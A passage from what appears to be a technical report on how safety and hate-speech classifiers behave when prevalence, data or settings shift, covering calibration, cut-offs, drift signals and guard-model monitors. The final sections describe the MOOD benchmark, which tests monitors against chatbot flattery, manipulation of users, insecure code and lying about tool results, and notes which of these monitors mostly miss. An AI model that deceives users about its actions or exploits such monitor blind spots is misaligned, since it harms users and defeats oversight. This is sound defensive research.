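Suppose a classifier checks N messages, and the prevalence is π. Then πN messages are harmful and (1 − π)N are harmless. With recall r, the classifier flags rπN of the harmful ones. With false positive rate f, it also flags f(1 − π)N of the harmless ones. Precision is the harmful share of these flags, and N cancels out:

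precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows what happens when a hypothetical classifier checks 100,000 messages. The classifier catches 80 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |

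The classifier is the same in every row. At 30 per cent prevalence, which is typical of a hate speech dataset, nearly nine in ten of its flags are correct. When prevalence falls to 0.7 per cent, only one in ten is correct, and F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.18. To make half of the flags correct at the lower prevalence without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 per cent to below 0.6 per cent.

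### A random day on Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well hate speech classifiers work at realistic prevalence. They started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they randomly sampled 240,000, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. "Hateful" meant an attack on people because of a characteristic such as religion or gender, while "offensive" covered other insults, threats and swearing.

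On average, 0.7 per cent of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India.

The researchers tested Perspective API, popular open classifiers for each language or country, and two prompted language models with 8 billion parameters. They ran these systems on HateDay, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests for known difficulties in detecting hate. Average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on the academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on HateDay.

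Perspective was usually the best of these classifiers on HateDay. Its average precision in each language was:

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97% | 40% | 38% |
| Spanish | 96% | 51% | 34% |
| German | 96% | 54% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| Indonesian | – | 66% | 11% |
| Arabic | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| English | 95% | 59% | 10% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | – | 31% | 7% |

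The best classifiers for each language scored an average of 23.1 per cent on HateDay for the five European languages and 9.3 per cent for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English was an exception, scoring close to Arabic even though it has far more labelled data than French (about 590,000 examples, compared with 18,000).

### How much of the fall is due to rarity

Average precision depends on prevalence, so some of the fall would have happened even if the classifiers ranked tweets equally well everywhere. The size of this effect can be estimated for English. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31 per cent of posts in English academic datasets are hateful, compared with 0.4 per cent in HateDay's English sample. The estimate assumes, like the earlier one for Southeast Asian requests, that the scores of hateful and other posts follow two bell curves of equal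 width. A classifier with an average precision of 59 per cent at 31 per cent prevalence would then have an average precision of only about 2 per cent at 0.4 per cent prevalence.

Perspective actually scored 10 per cent, which is better than rarity alone would predict. One likely reason is that most harmless tweets in a random sample are about everyday topics such as lunch or football, whereas those in academic datasets often come from searches for slurs and are harder to tell from hate. The estimate is rough because, at such low prevalence, it depends on the extreme ends of the curves. But it suggests that rarity could explain the whole fall in English.

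The other problems Tonneau and colleagues found help explain why scores on HateDay are not higher and why they vary so much between languages.

On average, 32 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were also more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of offensive ones. For every 100 hateful tweets, it would flag 80 of them, along with 25 offensive tweets in French or 190 in Portuguese. Even with no other false alarms, its precision would be 76 per cent in French and 30 per cent in Portuguese.

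Other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate speech to report or criticise it. Some replies were impossible to judge without the tweet they answered.

**Unfamiliar targets** were a common cause of missed hate. Political hatred made up 66 per cent of the hate in the German sample, the highest share in any sample, but few academic datasets cover it. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best classifier left out of its top 1 per cent.

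The researchers also compared the targets covered by the academic datasets for each language or country with the targets of real hate there. Classifiers did better where the targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. The correlation is based on only 12 samples, and the prevalence of hate may explain part of it. India, for example, had a relatively good match and the highest score, but it also had the most hate, which raises average precision by itself.

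### The same test with local training data

In their Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues tested the same classifiers at two very different prevalences, which helps separate the effect of rarity from that of poor training data. In a random sample of about 30,000 tweets by Nigerian users, only 49 (0.16 per cent) were hateful. In a second sample, of tweets that one of ten classifiers had scored highly, half were hateful. The table shows average precision.

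| Classifier | High-scoring sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-T, trained on American posts | 52% | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 60% | 3% |
| Perspective API | 60% | 4% |
| BERTweet, trained on Nigerian tweets | 89% | 34% |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on Nigerian tweets | 89% | 34% |

Each classifier does much worse on the random sample, mostly because hate is so rare there. But prevalence is the same for every classifier within a column, so it cannot explain why the classifiers trained on Nigerian tweets scored 34 per cent and Perspective scored 4 per cent. Training on about 4,000 labelled local tweets was enough to make that difference.

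The classifier trained on American posts also gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one of its words looks like an American slur for Jews.

Even the best classifiers were too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically. NaijaXLM-T had no cut-off at which both precision and recall were above 50 per cent, and the same was true of the best classifier for every language and country in HateDay.

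### How much people would have to review

A platform can have moderators check flagged posts before it removes anything. Precision then determines how much of their time goes on harmless posts. In the HateDay study, Tonneau and colleagues ranked each sample by the best classifier's scores and calculated how far down the list moderators would have to read:

- Reviewing the top 1 per cent of all tweets would catch 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most samples.
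- Reviewing the top 10 per cent would catch 70 to 90 per cent in most samples, but only 40 per cent in Turkish.

Reviewing ten per cent of a day's tweets would have meant reviewing 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If 0.7 per cent of all tweets were hateful and the reviewed tweets included 80 per cent of them, only about one in 18 reviewed tweets would be hateful.

The Nigerian classifier was more efficient. Reviewing 1 per cent of tweets, or about 9,200 a day, would catch 60 per cent of the hateful ones. Reviewing ten times as many would catch 76 per cent, but at the measured prevalence, moderators would read about 350 extra tweets for each additional hateful one they found.

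Both studies covered only Twitter and included few hateful tweets. HateDay's Kenyan sample had only 31, so its result is especially uncertain. Large platforms also have private classifiers and can use information such as user reports. The language models in both studies are old and mostly small. A leading model from late 2026 would probably rank tweets better, but it would still need a very low false positive rate to be precise when one tweet in 150 is hateful.

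### Good rankings with bad cut-offs

A classifier can rank texts fairly well and still fail in use because its cut-off is in the wrong place. Partly for this reason, Perspective caught only 2.7 per cent of toxic requests on ToxicChat at its recommended cut-off of 0.7. In Lin and colleagues' trial sample of 720 messages, those with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic, and a cut-off of about 0.04 would have missed only one of the 48 toxic messages.

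That lower cut-off helped the researchers decide which messages to read, but it would not have worked for automatic blocking. About 39 per cent of the trial messages scored above it, so only about one flag in six would have been correct. The researchers found no cut-off that separated toxic from harmless messages well. Adjusting the cut-off would have let an operator choose between more missed harm and more false alarms, a choice the recommended 0.7 did not allow.

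*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports average precision, F1 and false positive rates for many guard models, so readers can separate poor rankings from poor cut-offs. SEA-Guard itself is a family of guard models for Southeast Asia, trained on synthetic examples about local topics such as food, festivals and politics. The table shows results for chatbot replies in Thai on general safety topics.

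| Guard model | Average precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 6% |
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 24% |

ShieldGemma ranks replies less accurately than the others, but not nearly as badly as its F1 suggests. Its F1 and false positive rate imply that it caught only about 18 per cent of harmful replies, and a lower cut-off would have caught more.

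SEA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 rank the replies almost equally well. SEA-Guard's F1 is 6 points higher, but it flags about four times as many harmless replies. The higher F1 outweighs the extra false positives on a test where harmful replies are common. If only 1 per cent of replies were harmful, however, SEA-Guard's precision would be at most 4 per cent, even if it caught every harmful one.

The effect of the cut-off is even clearer on English replies about culturally sensitive subjects. The 8-billion-parameter versions of SEA-Guard and Qwen3Guard have almost the same average precision, 0.75 and 0.74, but SEA-Guard's F1 is 0.67 and Qwen3Guard's is 0.38. Most of this difference arises because SEA-Guard flags more replies, with a false positive rate of 15 per cent compared with Qwen3Guard's 2 per cent. The F1 gap is therefore weak evidence that training on local topics made SEA-Guard much better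 at recognising harm. All three sizes of SEA-Guard also flagged more than half of the harmless English requests about such subjects.

### When confidence does not match accuracy

Operators often treat a guard's score as a probability, for example by blocking a message automatically only when the score is at least 90 per cent. This makes sense only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the predictions it scores at 90 per cent are correct.

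**Expected calibration error** measures how far a classifier is from this. Researchers sort its N predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin B_m, they compare the share of correct predictions with the average confidence, and then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Suppose a guard makes 1,000 predictions. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 97 per cent and it is right 85 per cent of the time. On the other 200, its average confidence is 65 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 11 per cent.

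*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Average calibration errors ranged from 14 to 29 per cent on requests and from 11 to 28 per cent on replies. The models were mostly overconfident, and several reported confidence above 90 per cent for most of their predictions.

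Calibration also varied with the data. WildGuard's calibration error was 4 per cent on one set of requests and 34 per cent on another. It also depended on which chatbot's replies WildGuard was checking, ranging from 9 per cent for Qwen to 37 per cent for Koala. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard's 90 per cent confidence means the same thing on a new chatbot as it did in the developer's tests.

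Some of the confidence came from the user's request rather than the reply being classified. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of 63 per cent that the reply was safe if the request was safe, but only 16 per cent if the request was unsafe. Lenin and colleagues' guard also judged the request, even when it had a real reply to classify.

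#### Three ways to recalibrate

The standard correction is **temperature scaling**. If z_unsafe and z_safe are the guard's raw numbers for its two possible answers, the corrected score is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe) / T))

The temperature T is fitted to a set of labelled examples, and values above 1 make the guard less confident. If the difference between the two numbers is 4, the score is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. Changing T never changes how the texts rank by score or any decision at a cut-off of 0.5. But a cut-off of 0.9 would block this text at T = 1 and let it through at T = 2.

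Liu and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two methods that need no labelled data. Contextual calibration gives the guard an empty input, such as a space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. Llama Guard 3, for example, rated a space 90.5 per cent likely to be safe. If it then rates a real request 80 per cent likely to be safe, the method divides 80 by 90.5 and 20 by 9.5, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The request is now 70 per cent likely to be unsafe, so this method can change decisions. Batch calibration works similarly but estimates the bias from the guard's average prediction on a batch of unlabelled texts. The table shows calibration errors before and after each correction.

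| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, requests | 16% | 16% | 15% | 21% |
| WildGuard, requests | 14% | 14% | 24% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24% | 22% | 31% | 24% |
| WildGuard, replies | 19% | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11% | 15% | 33% | 15% |

Temperature scaling usually helped a little. Contextual calibration helped most guards on requests but made many much worse on replies. The researchers think batch calibration did poorly because the share of harmful texts varied between test sets. The method corrects for real differences in prevalence as if they were bias, so on a platform where harm is rare, it would raise scores and cause more false alarms.

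#### Recalibrating on similar data

Temperature scaling worked much better in a later study. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general language models and four guard models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. All six general models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature for each reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

The two studies tested different models, but the data used to choose the temperature probably matters too. Liu and colleagues chose it on one benchmark and applied it to the others. Hu chose it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so the two sets were alike. Temperature scaling seems to work well when an operator has labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will run, and much less well when the temperature was chosen on data from another setting.

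A well-calibrated classifier can still miss many harmful texts. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error, 13 per cent, but missed 54 per cent of harmful texts. Its confidence was also a poor guide to which decisions a person should check. When Hu removed the least confident half of its decisions, its error rate fell only from 32 to 25 per cent. For Gemma 2, which was less well calibrated, the error rate fell from 17 to 8 per cent.

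*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on another guard model, found that Qwen3Guard had high average precision but made many mistakes with a confidence above 90 per cent. Operators that send only uncertain cases to moderators would leave these mistakes unchecked.

Guard models that reason before they answer can have scores that are almost impossible to adjust, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8 per cent of one such guard's scores were effectively 0 or 1. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a cut-off strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of harmless content. A similar guard that gave its label without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent after temperature scaling.

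### Changes in the underlying model

Some safety classifiers work from a text's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. This takes little extra computation if the operator is already running the language model. But if the operator updates that model, the same text may get a different embedding, and the classifier may no longer work.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that tiny changes to a safety classifier's input embeddings are enough to make it useless. They trained simple linear classifiers on embeddings of 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, and then altered the test embeddings. ROC-AUC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85 to 73 per cent, and 72 per cent of the mistakes had a confidence above 80 per cent. An operator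 who monitored only average confidence might not have noticed the failure.

However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated the changes by adding random noise to the embeddings or moving them in other artificial ways. They never compared two versions of a language model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

The changes were also much larger than the paper suggests. It describes noise of size 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1 degree. But its formula applies the noise separately to each of 896 numbers, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Since the embedding has a length of 1, noise of that size would turn it by about 31 degrees.

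In one version of the experiment, the researchers moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. With a linear classifier, this adds the same number to every text's score before it is converted to a probability, so the ranking should hardly change. But the paper reports a ROC-AUC near 0.5, which suggests a mistake in the code or in the description of the method.

The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to detect, but it compares an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters to an untuned one with 0.6 billion. The difference in size could explain the result. Overall, the study is weak evidence about how much real updates damage classifiers. But retraining a small classifier on new embeddings of the same labelled texts takes little compute, so operators have little reason to risk keeping the old classifier after an update.

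### When a new cut-off is enough

Resetting the cut-off works best when only prevalence has changed and the classifier ranks texts well. If its scores were well calibrated at the old prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability at the new one. It is easiest to write with odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × (odds of new prevalence / odds of old prevalence)

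Moving from 30 per cent prevalence to 0.7 per cent multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by about 0.016. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to only a 13 per cent probability of harm. To flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not, the operator would have to raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.984.

The new cut-off would also miss more harmful content. Suppose the scores of the classifier from the start of this section follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful content and one for harmless content. At 0.7 per cent prevalence, the new cut-off would raise precision from 10 to about 72 per cent but lower recall from 80 to about 23 per cent. Only a classifier that ranked harmful content above harmless content more reliably could avoid most of this loss.

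The right cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful message is λ times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the operator should flag any message whose probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + λ). If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10 per cent.

Hu compares models by their average cost per message, which depends on the prevalence, the false positive rate f and the share of harmful texts missed, m:

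cost = (1 − π)f + πλm

By this measure, Hu finds OLMo 2 the best of the models when at most 5 per cent of texts are harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But if prevalence is 5 per cent and both mistakes are equally bad, OLMo 2 makes about 12 mistakes per 100 messages, while having no filter results in 5. A filter is worth using for rare harms only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. For the classifier at the start of this section, at 0.7 per cent prevalence, a miss would have to be about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

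Comparing average precision across languages can show whether a new cut-off is likely to help. For ShieldGemma's smallest version, the SEA-Guard paper reports these results on replies to the same kinds of requests:

| Language | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Thai | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Burmese | 0.57 | 0.03 |

The model ranks Thai replies almost as well as English ones, so a lower cut-off for Thai would probably recover most of the difference in F1. It ranks Burmese replies much less accurately, so a lower cut-off there would catch more harmful replies but also flag many more harmless ones. The operator would need a better model or a translator for Burmese.

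Recalibration is enough when the classifier already ranks texts well and the operator only needs its scores to match the actual probability of harm, for example to decide which messages to send to a moderator. It requires labelled texts from the new setting.

Neither remedy fixes concept shift. Suppose a guard scores a joke about religion at 0.3 and a threat at 0.6, and the operator expands into a country where the joke is a serious offence and the threat is still forbidden. A cut-off of 0.25 would catch both, but it would also flag every harmless message that scores between 0.25 and 0.6.

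## Measuring a shift and noticing it in use

Operators need labelled texts from the new setting to recalibrate a classifier, but they often have to decide whether to deploy it before they have any. They can use unlabelled texts to measure how much the new setting differs from the old one, and sometimes to detect a failure after deployment, but not to determine whether people in the new setting apply different rules.

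### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier h in a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples of unlabelled texts grow, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The **source error**, ε_S(h), is the share of source texts that h gets wrong. Developers can measure it on labelled source texts kept out of training.

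The **distance**, d(S, T), depends only on the texts. It compares how often two classifiers of the same type as h, such as two linear classifiers, disagree on source texts and on target texts. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any such pair, so it runs from 0 to 2. A large gap is a bad sign because two classifiers may agree on nearly all the source texts but disagree on half the target texts, and the source labels then give little reason to prefer either one.

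The last term, **λ**, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

To prove the limit, let h* be that best classifier. On target texts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on target texts than on source texts. On source texts, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the limit.

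When norms differ, λ is large. In the earlier example, two countries disagree about 20 per cent of posts. If the posts are the same in both, the distance is 0, but λ is at least 0.20. A classifier that is perfect in the first country is wrong about 20 per cent of posts in the second, and no measurement on unlabelled posts could reveal these errors.

Estimating λ requires labelled target texts, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough such texts would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible in their experiments on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, which is reasonable for product reviews but much less so for jokes about religion.

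An operator who can label a few hundred target texts can measure the target error directly instead of estimating it from theory. With 300 randomly chosen texts and an error rate of 20 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

The same theory covers how much weight to give source data when some labelled target data is available. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and fairly different source and target settings, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that source data should get no weight once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. The exact number comes from a loose bound, but the general reason is that source data biases the classifier towards the wrong answer for the target, and collecting more of it doesn't help.

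### Estimating the distance

Calculating d exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate it by training a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes the usual procedure. Label every source text 1 and every target text 0, train a linear classifier on part of this data, and measure its error rate ε on the rest. The approximate distance, called the proxy A-distance, is

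2(1 − 2ε)

Suppose a company has a filter trained on one newspaper's comments and collects 1,000 unlabelled texts from each of three possible new settings. The results might be:

| New setting | Error in telling source from target | Proxy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Another newspaper's comments | 45% | 0.20 |
| Chat in an online game | 20% | 1.20 |
| Requests to a chatbot | 3% | 1.88 |

The classifier can hardly tell the two newspapers apart, so their texts are close. It almost always recognises a chatbot request.

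These numbers are more useful for ranking settings than for predicting error rates. If the filter's source error is 8 per cent, the limit on its error for chatbot requests is 0.08 + 0.94 + λ, which is more than 100 per cent and so rules out no error rate. The proxy also underestimates the distance in the theorem, so even a low value does not guarantee a low error rate. The proxy can also exaggerate the practical problem. If every line of game chat began with a time stamp, the second classifier would separate the two sets perfectly, even if time stamps had no effect on the filter.

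The evidence is mixed on whether the distance predicts performance. Ben-David and colleagues found that classifiers for clothing reviews had higher error when they were trained on reviews of more distant product types. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) also found that most distance measures correlated with how well a classifier trained on one dataset did on another. But *UDALM* (2021), which compared ways of adapting BERT to new data, found no such correlation. The method with the lowest error on the new data had barely reduced the distance.

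These results are compatible, because the first two studies compared different pairs of datasets and the third compared training methods. An operator can reasonably use the distance to choose the closest of several sources. Training a model until it can no longer distinguish source from target is riskier, especially if the share of harmful texts differs between them. A model that represents both settings identically flags the same share of texts in each. If 30 per cent of source texts and 1 per cent of target texts are harmful, the model's error rates on source and target must add up to at least 29 per cent.

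*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes average thresholded confidence, a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled target texts. Suppose a classifier gets 10 per cent of source texts wrong. The developers find the confidence level that 10 per cent of source texts fall below, say 0.82. If 25 per cent of the target texts fall below 0.82, they predict a target error of 25 per cent.

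The prediction is accurate only if low confidence is equally correlated with mistakes in both settings. That is doubtful for guard models, whose calibration can vary widely between datasets. The method also does not detect concept shift.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers with several labelled datasets can simulate a move to a new setting. In **leave-one-dataset-out testing**, they train on all the datasets except one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until every dataset has been the test set. Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT this way on agent benchmarks. More commonly, developers mix all the datasets and split them at random, so every test text comes from a dataset the classifier has trained on.

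*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two procedures on classifiers that detect malicious prompts to chatbots and agents. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47 per cent of the prompts were malicious. Two datasets with the same format and purpose counted as one, so there were 17 rounds of testing. Each classifier was a linear model that used a language model's internal activations. The table gives ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

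| Language model | Random split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2B) | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance that a malicious prompt scored lower than a harmless one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each.

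Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem. On the six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. One of the six consists of harmless work emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of these emails when it had trained on others from the same collection, and 17 per cent when it had trained on none. A company that used such a filter with an email assistant could expect a rate closer to 17 per cent.

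Random splits inflate a classifier's measured accuracy partly because it can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 per cent of the time. This shortcut is only part of the explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

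The random-split scores also hid large differences between models. On one dataset, the classifier built on Llama caught 99 per cent of malicious prompts and the one built on the smallest Qwen caught none, although both had near-perfect scores on random splits.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the model to hide which dataset a prompt came from. The remedies changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets gave the worst result, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies harm, which is discouraging for methods like CATCH that try to separate hate from the platform it appears on.

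Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well a classifier transfers if the datasets resemble one another. Two of Fomin's datasets contained similar harmful requests. The classifier caught about 70 per cent of these requests on average when one of the two datasets was left out of training, but 45 per cent when both were left out.

The procedure also requires retraining the classifier many times on known data. An operator can't do this with a guard model whose developer keeps the training data private. The best substitute is to test the model on newly collected texts that cannot have been in its training data.

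### Signals in live traffic

After deployment, the easiest thing to monitor is the share of messages that the classifier flags. If only prevalence has changed, this share is enough to estimate the new prevalence, an idea that Lipton and colleagues developed into a general method. With recall r, false positive rate f and flagged share q, the prevalence is

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

The example classifier from the previous section had a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If it flags 8 per cent of messages on a new platform, the estimated prevalence is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4 per cent. But if new slang has raised the false positive rate to 7 per cent, the true prevalence is about 1.4 per cent. The flagged share is 8 per cent in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to tell them apart.

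In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several signals on two shifts. For the first, they applied a toxicity classifier trained on older Civil Comments data to comments from 2017. For the second, they applied a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech chosen to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows how much each signal changed.

| Signal | Later Civil Comments | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
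|---|---|---|
| Distance between the texts (alarm above 0.30) | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Average uncertainty (alarm above 0.03) | +0.007 | +0.219 |
| Average toxicity score (alarm above 0.03) | −0.001 | +0.141 |
| Share of texts flagged | −0.001 | +0.165 |
| Share of texts that were toxic and missed | +0.012 | +0.131 |

Only the last row requires labels. The signals based on the classifier's own scores rose sharply on DynaHate, where the classifier missed far more toxic posts. On the later Civil Comments data, none of the label-free signals triggered an alarm, although missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments, rose by 1.2 percentage points. This rise is small, so the experiment is only weak evidence that such signals do not detect serious failures.

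A classifier misses a toxic comment when it scores the comment as harmless, so a sharp rise in insults that use unfamiliar slang can leave both the average score and the share of comments flagged unchanged.

Noticing a shift also doesn't guarantee a good repair. Xin and colleagues updated the Jigsaw classifier with 800 labelled DynaHate posts, mostly ones that had been difficult for it to classify. Recall rose from 71 to 85 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 56 to 60 per cent. Judging by their figures, about 55 per cent of the test posts were toxic, so labelling every post toxic would have been nearly as accurate.

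Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead leave the safety classifier unchanged and add a small layer that estimates whether each of its decisions is correct. A change in these estimates can warn of a shift without any labels. In a test, the system detected all ten attack campaigns, each from a category of harm absent from the layer's training. They could fix most episodes of drift by updating only the added layer. A sudden campaign is probably easier to detect than a gradual change in slang, and the layer can't learn a new policy until someone labels examples under it.

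### Detecting unfamiliar conversations

An operator can check whether each conversation resembles the guard model's training data, instead of averaging over all traffic. It is hard to test whether this helps with existing guards, because outsiders don't know which failures those guards were trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guards on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD.

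The restricted data has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers built seven test sets of chatbot misbehaviour that this data excludes, such as extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and lying about whether a tool had worked. A language model checked samples of the training data and usually found these behaviours in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. The base models' original training on web text probably included descriptions of such behaviour, so the failures were new only relative to the guards' safety training.

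The researchers set each guard's cut-off so that it flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. The guard built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then caught 91 per cent of familiar unsafe conversations, but an average of 39 per cent across the seven new sets. It caught 83 per cent of the controlling replies and none of the insecure code.

The researchers added two measures of unfamiliarity. **Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a model on safe conversations, then had it assign a probability p_i to each of the n tokens in a new conversation, given the tokens before it:

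perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Unusual wording gets lower probabilities and therefore a higher perplexity.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a conversation is from the typical safe one inside the guard model. The researchers took the guard's final-layer activations for the safe training conversations and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations x, the distance is

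D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation 5 units from the mean on the first has a distance of 5, while one 5 units from the mean on the second has a distance of only 0.5, because safe conversations often differ that much on the second activation.

The final score is the guard's score plus a multiple of the unfamiliarity score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, then reset the cut-off to keep false alarms on familiar safe conversations at 1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many harmless Swahili conversations each system flagged.

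| System (Gemma 2, 9B) | Recall on new failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Using both measures together raised recall by 7 points. On the project's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, Mahalanobis distance alone scores 46.7 per cent and the combination scores 46.5, so perplexity may add nothing. Perplexity also requires running another language model, whereas the guard has already computed the activations that Mahalanobis distance uses.

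Feng and colleagues also compared these gains with those from using a larger guard. Adding both measures to a guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 raised recall from 29.3 to 36.7 per cent. Using a guard about 20 times as large instead raised it to 36.0 per cent. Among the Gemma guards, however, the smallest reached 34.8 per cent with both measures, while the largest reached 40.4 per cent without them and gained almost nothing when they were added. The researchers suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly.

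The measures helped least where the guard was weakest. No system caught even 20 per cent of the insecure code or of the lies about tools. In those lies, only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably solve this either. Guards trained on six of the new sets and tested on the seventh had substantially better recall for a few kinds of failure, but most of the gain on the others seemed to come from similarity between particular test sets.

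### Why harmless Swahili looks dangerous

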